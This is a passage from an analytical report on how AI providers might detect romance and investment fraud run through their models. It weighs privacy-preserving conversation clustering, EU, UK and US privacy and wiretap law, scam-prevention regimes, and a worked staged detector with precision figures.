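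*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Google researchers that works much like Clio, but adds noise when it groups chatbot conversations and again when it counts each group's members. It drops a group if the noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts too. Another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

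Liu and colleagues measured the loss of topics by checking how many of those found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. In this table, the total ε is the sum of the ε values used at each stage.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No added privacy | None | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
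| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting, ε = 5, gives a weak formal guarantee, because a result can be up to about 148 times more likely with your conversation than without it. At ε = 17, the limit is about 24 million times. The real leakage may be far smaller, because these limits describe the worst case. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania still weakened their attack at ε = 25. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio.

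The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A fraud team would have the same problem if its keyword list contained "relationships" and "finance" but nothing closer to romance baiting. Rare topics probably disappear first, since the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 as privacy protection became stricter.

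A larger dataset seems to help a great deal. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained roughly 800 groups, some as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". Random sampling probably explains part of this result, because any one conversation was unlikely to be in the data. The noise also matters less when a group has thousands of members. Other methods may lose less detail, and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares one with a Urania-style system.

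Both Google studies apply differential privacy to individual conversations rather than to people. If someone had 200 conversations in the data, the guarantee would weaken from ε = 0.04 for each conversation to ε = 8 for all of them together. For the same reason, differential privacy wouldn't necessarily hide a large fraud. An operator with 100,000 similar conversations could still produce a visible group, while one victim who asked for advice would be well protected.

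### Scanning everyone, then naming the accounts

The main objection to all these systems is that software still processes the text. Urania's noise protects what Google publishes, but the company must first collect the conversations and run a model over them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the risks of holding so much data in one place. Clio also creates a short description of what each person wanted, which is much easier to search than a transcript.

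Supporters usually reply that the model has to process every message anyway. They can also argue that grouping conversations exposes far fewer of them to staff than random reading would, and that research needs only a sample, so most conversations are never analyzed. The sampling argument is weaker for fraud detection, because a sample large enough to describe general use can easily miss a small fraud ring.

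The second part of the objection is harder to answer. A description of a group doesn't tell the provider which accounts to ban. To stop a fraud, the provider has to identify the accounts behind the group, and then the people in it are no longer anonymous, including any companion-app users whom the software grouped with the scammers. Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem, because a result that barely depends on any one conversation can't identify which conversations to investigate.

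Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and defend it by saying that few staff have access and that people review a case before acting on it. That is a reasonable defence of a targeted investigation, but whether privacy law allows the scanning that comes before it is a separate question. The privacy results from the research version, such as the absence of private details in group summaries, shouldn't count as evidence about the safety version, because the safety version lacks some of the same protections.

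For API traffic, a provider could preserve more anonymity by tracing a group of conversations only to the operators. It might learn that three companies produced 90% of a group of romantic conversations, then look at their store listings and system prompts before opening any chats. The end users would stay unnamed during that first check. This doesn't work for ordinary chat accounts, where the account holder is usually the person typing. The provider also needs to have the text, and Anthropic excluded from Clio some customers with zero data retention agreements, under which it doesn't store their conversations.

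## What privacy law permits and what fraud law asks for

Suppose a provider scores every account for signs of relationship fraud. One account scores highly, so staff open 20 of its conversations and find a persona like "Ella" recommending gold. They ban the account and send its phone number and email address to a messaging service. Of these steps, reading the intimate messages is the hardest to justify under European law, while American federal law restricts sharing them more than reading them. The main scam-prevention laws don't require a company that only supplies an AI model to take any of these steps.

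### Scoring accounts in the EU and UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Scammers would refuse consent, so a provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set three conditions for this basis in its *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in final form in November 2026. The provider's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and current. The processing must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would reasonably work just as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's interest.

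Fraud prevention can meet the first condition. The EDPB's consultation draft of *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) recognised a company's interest in stopping customers from misusing its service, and other people's interest in having fraud discouraged and detected. Those people would include the fraud's targets, who aren't the provider's customers. Under the draft, however, a general reference to "combating fraud" in a privacy policy is not enough. The company should name the type of fraud, which must be serious, and work out which data it needs to prevent it. The final version still has a section on fraud.

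Under the second condition, whether a provider may read messages depends partly on how well it can detect fraud from usage patterns. If account records and traffic exposed the same frauds as a content scanner, the provider couldn't justify the scanner. The published cases suggest that account records and traffic would miss some frauds, since a scam compound's traffic can look like a shop's customer support. But no provider has published a comparison of the two methods, and the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the provider.

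A related principle, data minimisation, limits a company to the data it needs. It favours checking account records, store listings and system prompts before opening conversations, and opening 20 conversations rather than 2,000. Traffic logs tied to a person's account are also personal data, so a provider that uses them has to pass the three-part test even if it reads no conversations. The EDPB's draft cited an earlier warning that security tools can lead to large-scale, intrusive analysis of both content and metadata.

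The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting and preventing crime. A company that relies on one of these doesn't have to weigh it against people's rights, though the processing must still be necessary.

A scanner has to process honest Europeans' accounts to find the scammers, and European law protects those customers, though it may not protect a scam worker in Cambodia who uses an American company's service. The GDPR also normally requires a company to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, such as the scammers' targets. It makes exceptions where this would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of the processing. A provider would probably need an exception, because it often has no way to contact a target.

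### Romantic messages as sensitive data

The GDPR gives special protection to data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only under one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include legitimate interests.

The EU's Court of Justice reads the category of sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the name of an official's partner was sensitive data because publishing it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a man's flirtatious message to "Ella" is probably sensitive even if it isn't explicit.

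In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that a company's intention doesn't matter, and that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A provider may therefore not avoid the prohibition by arguing that it is looking for investment fraud and not for information about anyone's sex life. However, the case concerned data that Facebook collected from other websites and apps, so a court might treat fraud detection differently.

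The available exceptions are hard to apply here. One requires explicit consent, but accepting a provider's general terms doesn't count, and the target of a scam hasn't accepted any terms. Another covers processing for a "substantial public interest", but only on the basis of a specific EU or national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 is such a law. It allows companies to process sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A provider in an EU country without a similar law has a much weaker case for scanning romantic messages.

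Payment cards and request times don't normally reveal anything about a customer's sex life, which is probably the best legal argument for detecting fraud from usage patterns. A derived signal such as "share of romantic conversations" does reveal something about it, even if staff see only the number.

The result of the scan may also be sensitive, because the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal offences. It is debatable whether a score of 0.9 for suspected fraud counts as such data. A file that describes a named person as a romance scammer is more likely to count, which is a reason to record "broke the rule on undisclosed personas" when the provider has established only that.

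### Conversations that belong to a business customer

European law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. For a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI is the controller. For an app built on an AI provider's API, the app's operator is usually the controller of its end users' data and the AI provider is the processor.

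Under the GDPR, an AI provider acting as a processor must follow the instructions of its customer, the controller. But a dating studio that hides its AI personas won't instruct its provider to look for fraud. If the provider scans the conversations anyway for its own purposes, it becomes the controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and has to inform the end users, most of whom have never heard of the provider.

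A provider can use its contract to reserve the right to monitor for abuse, and the operator agrees by signing. But the end users didn't sign, so the provider still needs a legal basis for using their data. An honest operator may also object. For example, the developer of a companion app may have told customers that nobody outside the company sees their conversations, and a provider's fraud review could make that untrue.

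The provider has a simpler relationship with the operator. The provider is the controller of the operator's billing records and, if the operator is an individual, owes that person the usual data protection rights. Checks on payment cards, network addresses and public store listings therefore avoid most of the difficulty.

### Bans decided by software

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A ban that closes a freelancer's business may qualify, though losing a chatbot that suggests recipes probably doesn't. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) don't rule out that a recommender system's choice of content could also qualify if it has serious consequences.

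Having a person approve each ban may not exempt a provider from the rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves every ban based on the fraud score would therefore give the provider little protection. Reviewers need enough time and evidence to disagree with the score.

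The UK relaxed its general rule on automated decisions in the 2025 Act but kept a stricter one for significant decisions based on sensitive data. A fully automated ban based on a shared payment card is therefore easier to defend in the UK than one based on sexual messages. The UK also kept the right to contest an automated decision and have a person review it.

### Whether the rules for messaging services apply

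The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits listening to or monitoring other people's communications without their consent. If it applied to chatbots, a provider couldn't rely on legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's legal bases for processing data. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that these bases are unavailable where the special ePrivacy rules govern the processing, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Inteligo Media*.

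The ePrivacy Directive covers messaging services that let people communicate directly with one another. An ordinary chatbot conversation probably falls outside it, because the user is writing to software. A translation request probably does too, because a service such as WhatsApp carries the message and the AI provider only translates it. A group chat between several people and a bot would be harder to exclude. If the directive did apply, fraud scanning would be hard to do legally. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exemption so that messaging services could keep scanning voluntarily for child sexual abuse material, and that exemption didn't cover fraud.

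The Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on intermediaries, which are services that transmit or store information for their users. Companies may still look for illegal content voluntarily. According to the EDPB (2026), respondents to a consultation welcomed the regulators' confirmation that legitimate interests may be the legal basis for such voluntary investigations.

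The EU's Digital Services Act partly covers ChatGPT. In August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from the service, including the spread of illegal content. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. The question matters for romance fraud because a scam worker who asks ChatGPT to translate a love letter is using the chat function.

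An API fits the DSA's definition of a hosting service less well than a chat product does, because a chat product stores conversations for its users, while an API may answer a request and keep nothing. If an API is not an intermediary service, its provider avoids the DSA's duties but also loses the DSA's protection against a general duty to monitor. The main legal limits on a law requiring scanning would then be the EU's fundamental rights to privacy and data protection.

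### American wiretap and storage law

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting communications, but it generally makes an exception when one party consents. OpenAI can argue that it is a party to ChatGPT conversations, because users are writing to its service, and that users accepted terms allowing it to monitor for abuse. For an API, the provider can point to the operator's consent. OpenAI also doesn't intercept a target's WhatsApp message when a scammer pastes it into ChatGPT, because the message has already arrived.

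The Act also allows a communications provider to monitor when necessary to protect its own "rights or property". In the 1970s, courts applied this exception to phone companies that monitored lines for "blue boxes", devices that let callers avoid paying. A provider tracing stolen API keys is in a similar position. But when a scam group pays its bills, the targets lose money and the provider doesn't. The provider could argue that it is protecting its right to enforce its terms, but that is a less natural reading of the exception than the one in the blue-box cases, so consent is a safer argument.

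Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts the disclosure of stored messages but lets a service look at messages on its own systems. Congress wrote it for email and for companies that stored or processed data for others. An API resembles those companies' services, but the part of the Act that covers them protects messages only if the provider isn't authorized to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. Terms that allow abuse investigations may therefore remove the conversations from the Act's protection. A chat product is also hard to classify because the Act doesn't mention services that are themselves one side of the conversation.

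State law is a greater risk. California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of companies such as Verizon and Home Depot sued over AI software that listened to their support calls and assisted the staff. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer who had phoned Domino's sued the company whose AI voice assistant took the order. Judges allowed both suits to continue in 2025 without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

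Much depends on whether a vendor is a tool of the business, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening in. In both cases, the judges considered whether the vendor was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its products. In an earlier case, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court was more favorable to vendors and treated one as an extension of the business that hired it.

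The capability test could discourage fraud detection, although these cases weren't about that. A vendor that promises to use conversations only as its customer instructs looks more like a tape recorder and is safer from such suits, but it gives up the freedom to investigate that customer. Suppose the 25,000 people who talked to the dating studio's personas had all lived in California and each had one successful claim. The damages would be $125 million, and a provider that had scanned the messages to protect those people could be among the defendants. It would argue that they had consented, but they didn't know that an AI company was involved.

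### Companies that must look for scams

Governments are putting more pressure on companies to detect fraud, but mostly on those that handle payments or carry messages.

| Rules | Who must comply | Position of an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecommunications companies and large messaging, search and social media services | Not covered for supplying a model; web search is arguable |
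| UK Online Safety Act | Search engines and services where users share content | Covered for some chatbot features, but not for an API alone |
| EU payment services rules | Payment providers and, in some cases, online platforms | Covered only if it also runs such a platform |
| Singapore's 2026 codes | Messaging, social media and e-commerce services | Not covered for supplying a model |

Australia has the most comprehensive scheme. The government designated the first three sectors in May 2026, and most duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to the financial regulator ASIC's page *Scams Prevention Framework*. The Australian Treasury's draft designation, *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2025* (2025), covered messaging, search and social media services with at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia. It also covered smaller services whose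 corporate group had revenue of A$100 million in Australia or A$1 billion worldwide. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the final designation describes the sectors in the same way. A provider whose chatbot searches the web might qualify as a search service, but one that only sells API access would not.

The Australian definition of a scam covers any attempt to engage a consumer that appears deceptive and would cause loss or harm if it worked, so "Ella" could be running a scam before she mentions money. The government proposes to exclude misleading conduct by legitimate businesses from the definition. A studio that fills a dating app with AI personas might try to rely on that exclusion, although its claim to be legitimate would be weak.

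Regulated companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The draft code for banks would require them to monitor accounts and transactions and to block accounts associated with scams. A bank would also have to assess the risks before disrupting an account, and reverse the disruption as soon as practicable if there was no scam. An AI provider could adopt similar safeguards against mistaken bans.

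Under the proposed compensation guidelines, regulated companies that had failed in their duties would normally share the loss equally, regardless of the role of anyone who isn't regulated. Suppose a woman loses A$30,000, and her bank, her phone company and a messaging service have all breached their duties. Each would pay A$10,000. An AI provider would pay nothing because it is outside the framework, even if it had translated every message and ignored a warning about the account.

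Under the UK's Online Safety Act, search engines and services that let users share content must deal with illegal material, including fraud. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act can cover chatbots that search the web or let people share AI-generated content with other users. It did not cover private conversations with chatbots that do neither. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots. The extension would cover the right kind of company, but a duty aimed at what a chatbot says to its user may do little about a scam worker who uses it to translate.

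The largest UK services also have duties concerning paid-for scam advertisements. Ofcom adopted its register of these higher-category services in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted register of categorised services* (2026). These duties cover ads like those for "Klub Romantis", but they don't apply to the company that wrote the ad copy.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many scam victims, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The EU has agreed narrower rules, which cover banks, other payment providers and, in some cases, online platforms, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Payment providers that lack suitable fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses. They must also give a full refund when a scammer impersonates one of their employees, provided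 the customer reports it to the police and the provider, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Someone who sends money to "Ella" doesn't qualify for that refund and would have to show that the bank's precautions were inadequate.

Another law firm, Linklaters, explains that an online platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to repay a payment provider that has reimbursed the victim. The accounting firm Ecovis expects the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication, according to its newsletter *RegRally Insights* (2026). A parliamentary committee voted on the text in May 2026, so the rules can't take effect before 2028.

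Singapore issued three codes of practice in August 2026 for messaging, social media and e-commerce services. They apply to companies such as WhatsApp, Telegram and TikTok, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore tightens scam rules for social media, messaging and eCommerce platforms*. C4ADS (2026) does direct its proposals for identity checks and traffic tracking at AI developers, but no company has to follow them.

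### Should providers have a duty to scan?

The watchdogs quoted by AP say that American technology companies could do more against scams but lack the legal, regulatory and business incentives to do so. AP found no evidence that the companies it examined had broken the law, but a company can comply fully with the law and still have little reason to investigate a profitable customer. In the earlier translation example, the vendor spent about $3,600 a month with its provider. The provider would lose that income if it banned the vendor, and would bear none of the targets' losses if it didn't.

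The Payments Association (2026), the trade body for British payment firms, makes a related argument. It says that payment firms have to reimburse victims while social media and other platforms have no equivalent obligation, and it calls for enforceable standards. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost of reimbursement, but it is right about the incentive, because a company that pays for a fraud has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

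An AI provider may also be the only company with a readable copy of a scam conversation, when the scam worker uses its service to translate both sides. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages unless a user reports them, and the bank sees only a transfer. A supporter of regulation could reasonably argue that the provider shouldn't be free to ignore this evidence.

Privacy groups are concerned first with the people whose messages would be scanned. Organisations such as European Digital Rights have long opposed compulsory scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse material, and many of their arguments are stronger against scanning for fraud. Unlike an abuse image, which anyone can recognise as harmful, a romantic message may be harmless or part of a fraud depending on facts outside the text. In the earlier example with 20 fraudulent accounts among 100,000, the test flagged 567 accounts,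 of which 549 were honest, and most of those honest accounts had intimate conversations.

A legal duty to detect fraud could make this worse. If regulators fine a provider for missed frauds but not for mistaken bans, it will scan more and ban sooner. Once the scanner exists, a government can order the provider to look for other things. Well-organised fraud groups can switch to open models on their own servers, but people who discuss their marriages with a chatbot will mostly stay with the ordinary services and lose privacy.

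In the United States, requiring companies to search for fraud could also raise a constitutional problem. Courts generally treat a company that voluntarily searches its own service as a private party, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches don't apply. If Congress required the search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted for the government and ask the court to exclude the evidence. Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem because it requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search.

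Both sides are partly arguing about different duties. A provider can investigate a specific lead, refuse stolen cards and check what a large customer sells without scanning every conversation. The EU's payment rules already take this approach with platforms, whose liability begins when someone tells them about fraudulent content. A similar duty for AI providers would have given OpenAI a legal reason to act on WhatsApp's tip about Poipet. It would miss frauds that nobody reports, which are common because targets rarely know which AI company is involved. Even so, the case for requiring providers to act on leads is much stronger than the case for requiring scanning, because leads have started several known investigations and no published test shows that scanning can distinguish a fraudulent romance from an honest one.

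Australia has not settled how to balance effective regulation with personal privacy either. In a consultation, the Australian Treasury (2026) asked whether its draft codes struck the right balance.

### Telling other companies

The provider in the opening example sent a phone number and an email address to a messaging service. In the EU, both are personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for sharing them and the recipient needs one for using them. A legitimate interest in preventing a specific fraud could cover a short list of accounts that staff have checked. Sending every account with a high score would be much harder to justify, because many belong to honest people and the recipient might ban them too.

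Some indicators avoid the problem because they don't identify a person. A provider can share the name of a product such as KT, the web address of a fake trading platform, or a standard persona that appears in thousands of prompts. But if the persona uses stolen photographs of a real person, the photographs are that person's data.

Companies sometimes exchange hashed phone numbers so that each can look for matches without seeing the other's full list. Hashing offers limited protection, since a computer can hash every possible phone number and compare the results. The EU is discussing changes to its rules on such data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.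 They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so companies should treat hashed numbers as personal data for now.

Where the US Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may share account records, such as a phone number or network address, with another company, but it may share messages only under an exception, such as when the user consents or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. Evidence from usage patterns is therefore easier to share than evidence from messages.

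Formal channels for sharing fraud intelligence mostly exclude AI providers. The EU's new rules require payment providers to share fraud information with each other. Australia plans rules by the end of 2027 for sharing among the companies it regulates, and a 2001 US law protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering. AI providers have to use voluntary arrangements, such as the March 2026 accord against online scams, and bear the legal risk themselves.

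### Telling the police

European law lets a company report a crime it comes across but restricts collecting evidence for the police. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company generally can't claim a legitimate interest in gathering data to help prosecute crimes. In its 2024 draft, the EDPB concluded that a company may report offences it occasionally becomes aware of, but may not systematically collect data in order to report them. A provider should therefore build its detector to enforce its own rules and protect people from fraud. It can still report the serious cases it finds, as long as the information is accurate and relevant.

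A report to the FBI about a European customer must also satisfy the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad. The EDPB's draft says a company may have a legitimate interest in complying with a foreign authority's request, but the person's rights can outweigh that interest.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act is stricter about voluntary disclosures to the government than to other companies. One exception allows a provider to give the police messages that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. It is hard to argue that a provider inadvertently obtained a message that its fraud scanner was designed to find. The provider can instead tell the police that it has relevant records and let them obtain a warrant, which also requires a judge's approval before the police see the messages.

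Evidence that workers are captives can change what a provider may or must report. The American Act allows disclosure to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, which could cover a worker who describes beatings or a planned escape. In the EU, the DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and its recitals give human trafficking as an example. If ChatGPT's stored conversations count as hosting, OpenAI may have to report that somebody is holding a worker in Poipet prisoner, but not that the worker is defrauding a German widower.

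## A detector in stages, worked through with numbers

European data protection law favours checking an account's records before its conversations, and a provider can build its detector to work in that order. All the account figures in this example are assumptions, because no provider has published real ones. A test for many simultaneous intimate conversations flagged 567 of 100,000 API accounts: 18 fraudulent, 450 lawful look-alikes and 99 others. It missed two more fraudulent accounts, so there were 20 in total.

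### From 567 accounts to 17

| Stage | Evidence | Fraudulent | Look-alikes | Others | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy test | Software's scores for conversations | 18 | 450 | 99 | 3% | 90% |
| Account-integrity checks | Registration, payment and network records | 16 | 18 | 5 | 41% | 80% |
| Prompt comparison | System prompts and public advertising | 15 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 75% |

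The integrity checks look for disposable email addresses, virtual cards, known proxies and details that match those of banned accounts. The example assumes that 16 of the 18 frauds fail these checks but only 18 of the 450 look-alikes do. Precision rises sharply because a fraud is about 22 times as likely to fail as a look-alike.

That ratio is generous, but it has some basis. The vast majority of the fake dating studio's accounts had ties to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts connected to such networks. It then tries to trace those accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The 18 look-alikes might include honest customers of a reseller.

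Next, software compares the system prompt of each of the remaining 39 accounts with the app's public description. If the prompt describes a 28-year-old woman named Ella, the software drops the account if the store listing offers an AI girlfriend but keeps it if the listing advertises real singles nearby. Two honest accounts remain, perhaps because their listings are vague and never mention AI. The comparison also misses one fraudulent account, whose prompt may contain only "translate this message".

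The provider has to know which app the traffic belongs to. Some prompts name the product. If they don't, the provider can ask the operator, though a fraudster could reply with a link to someone else's legitimate app. An investigator can check the answer by sending a test message through that app.

Finally, a person reviews 17 accounts, 15 of them fraudulent. If she opens 20 conversations from each, she sees 40 from honest accounts. Opening 20 from each of the original 567 accounts would have shown her 10,980 from honest accounts. In clear cases, the prompt and the listing may be enough for her to decide without opening any conversations.

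The intimacy test is the most intrusive automated step, because software scores conversations in all 100,000 accounts. The provider can avoid most of this by running the integrity checks first. If each group fails those checks at the same rate as before, about 5,000 accounts go on to the intimacy test, and the same 39 remain afterwards. Software never scores conversations in the other 95% of accounts.

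### One prompt instead of thousands of conversations

Suppose each of the 39 apps has 2,000 users, and each user has one conversation of 1,700 tokens. The conversations total about 133 million tokens. The 39 system prompts, at 500 tokens each, total 19,500 tokens, which a person could read in about an hour.

The prompt can also be better evidence than a single conversation, because it contains the operator's instructions for dealing with everyone. If 3% of users ask for a video call, a reviewer who samples 20 conversations has a 54% chance of seeing no such request, and so of missing the persona's excuses. The instruction to make those excuses is in the prompt.

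Prompts vary, and some contain private details. The dating studio had more than 4,700 personas, so the names and hobbies must have differed even if the surrounding instructions didn't. A companion app may also add what it remembers about a user, such as a recent divorce. Software can compare prompts from many conversations and show the reviewer only the passages that appear in nearly all of them, which would include the rule about video calls but not the divorce.

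None of this works for ordinary chat accounts, because they have no operator's prompt. The company behind a chatbot writes its standing instructions, which are much the same for every user. Some users save their own instructions, but a scam worker who pastes in messages for translation doesn't need to. Most of the scam workers in OpenAI's cases used chat accounts, so for them the detector would lose the stage that raised precision from 41% to 88%. Free accounts also lack the payment records that help the previous stage. For chat accounts, a provider depends on leads from other companies, links to accounts it has already banned, or the conversations themselves.

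### Fraudsters with clean accounts

A fraud group might get past the integrity checks by registering a real company and paying with an ordinary card. If the checks keep only 5 of the 18 remaining frauds, recall cannot exceed 25% (5 of 20), however good the later stages are.

The provider might not notice the 15 frauds the detector misses, because they never reach reviewers. If the prompt comparison keeps all five frauds and the same two look-alikes, precision is still 71%, and reviewers see a detector that is usually right.

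One remedy is to review a random sample of the accounts that the integrity checks cleared. In this version of the example, the checks clear 539 of the 567 accounts, including 13 frauds. A sample of 100 cleared accounts would contain two or three of those frauds on average, which is enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it precisely.

The provider could also compare prompts with advertising for all 567 accounts. If the comparison keeps the same share of each group as before, 17 frauds and 50 look-alikes reach the reviewer. Recall rises to 85% and precision falls to 25%. Software reads 528 more prompts than in the first version, and the reviewer examines 67 accounts instead of 17.

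That is little extra work for a company with 100,000 API customers, and prompts are much less private than conversations. It would be better to use the integrity checks to decide which accounts reviewers see first than to rule any out. But software then has to score everyone's conversations for intimacy.

### Cheap tests, summaries and access logs

Providers already use a similar arrangement, called a classifier cascade, on individual exchanges. A test that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a stronger test that needs more. In January 2026, Anthropic published such a system, Constitutional Classifiers++, designed to block help with weapons, including chemical and biological ones. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Fraud detection would probably make more mistakes,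 because a scammer's message such as "Have you eaten yet?" isn't alarming by itself, unlike a request for a nerve agent. No provider has published equivalent figures for relationship fraud.

If the cheap test costs *c*₁ per conversation, the strong test costs *c*₂, and the cheap test passes on a share *p* of conversations, the average cost per conversation is *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂. Suppose the strong test costs the same as Clio did in 2024, about 49 cents per 1,000 conversations, and the cheap test costs 1 cent per 1,000 and passes on 2%. The cascade then costs about 2 cents per 1,000. For 100 million conversations a month, that is about $2,000, compared with $49,000 for running the strong test on all of them.

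A large provider could afford either, so privacy and reviewers' time are better reasons for the stages than cost. The stages also miss some frauds. If the cheap test forwards 90% of them and the strong test recognises 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%.

Software can summarise an account's activity before a reviewer opens any conversations. In 2025 Anthropic described a method called hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. Applied to fraud, the result might show that an account runs 60 romantic personas and that 12 conversations mention gold, so the reviewer could open only those 12. The summary should describe what happened without calling it a scam, because a reviewer who reads "romance scam" first may interpret everything afterwards as part of one.

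The provider can also limit and record who opens conversations. A sensible rule would require a reviewer to enter a reason before opening a conversation, the provider to log each one she opens, and a colleague to check a sample of the entries. Large business customers can now control some of this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a monitoring system that can keep conversations in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit log.

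### What survives zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a business customer's content after answering. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Customers can apply to have their content left out of them. Anthropic offers similar terms to approved customers, with exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

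These terms don't protect scam workers who use ordinary ChatGPT accounts, because zero data retention never applied to consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. They could protect a vendor of scam software if the provider approved that vendor for them.

| Evidence | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Registration, payment and network records | Remain |
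| Number, length and timing of requests | Remain |
| Scores computed while the model answers | Remain if the provider keeps classifier results |
| System prompt | Software can read it again with the next request |
| Earlier conversations | Gone, unless an exception applies |

The staged detector can therefore run as far as the prompt comparison. The reviewer at the end has a harder job, because she may have a score and a store listing but no text. She could ask the operator for the prompt, but a fraudster can send a harmless one. Software could check the submitted prompt against a fingerprint of the one the operator actually uses, if the contract lets the provider keep that fingerprint.

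When an app resends the whole conversation, software can score months of courtship as the latest message arrives and store only the score. It could detect the change from affection to investments without storing the messages. It would fail on isolated lines sent for translation.

The larger loss is the ability to compare conversations. Software that discards each conversation after scoring it can't detect that a hundred people heard the same story about an illness, unless someone had already set it to count illnesses. Nobody can later analyze the conversations for something new or check whether a score of 0.9 was right.

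Anthropic made a similar point in September, saying that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and immediately discarding it is not enough. It was defending its unpopular policy, introduced on 9 June 2026, of retaining data for 30 days even for customers with zero data retention. But the argument fits relationship fraud well, because each conversation in the dating-app network looked harmless by itself.

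But the policy covers only Mythos-class models and others with similar capabilities, and relationship fraud doesn't need such capable models. Only one of the misuse cases in the eight months that Anthropic published involved such a model, and that case involved copying Claude's abilities. A scam group using a cheaper model could still be under the older terms.

### Monitoring without access for staff

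Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's replacement for that compulsory retention. Software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's storage and sends any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system entered public beta in November and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

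This arrangement suits a bank when an employee misuses Claude or someone steals its API key. In relationship fraud the customer may be the fraudster, and the dating studio would learn from an alert that it had been noticed. The signals Anthropic names are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, so the system may not check for romance fraud.

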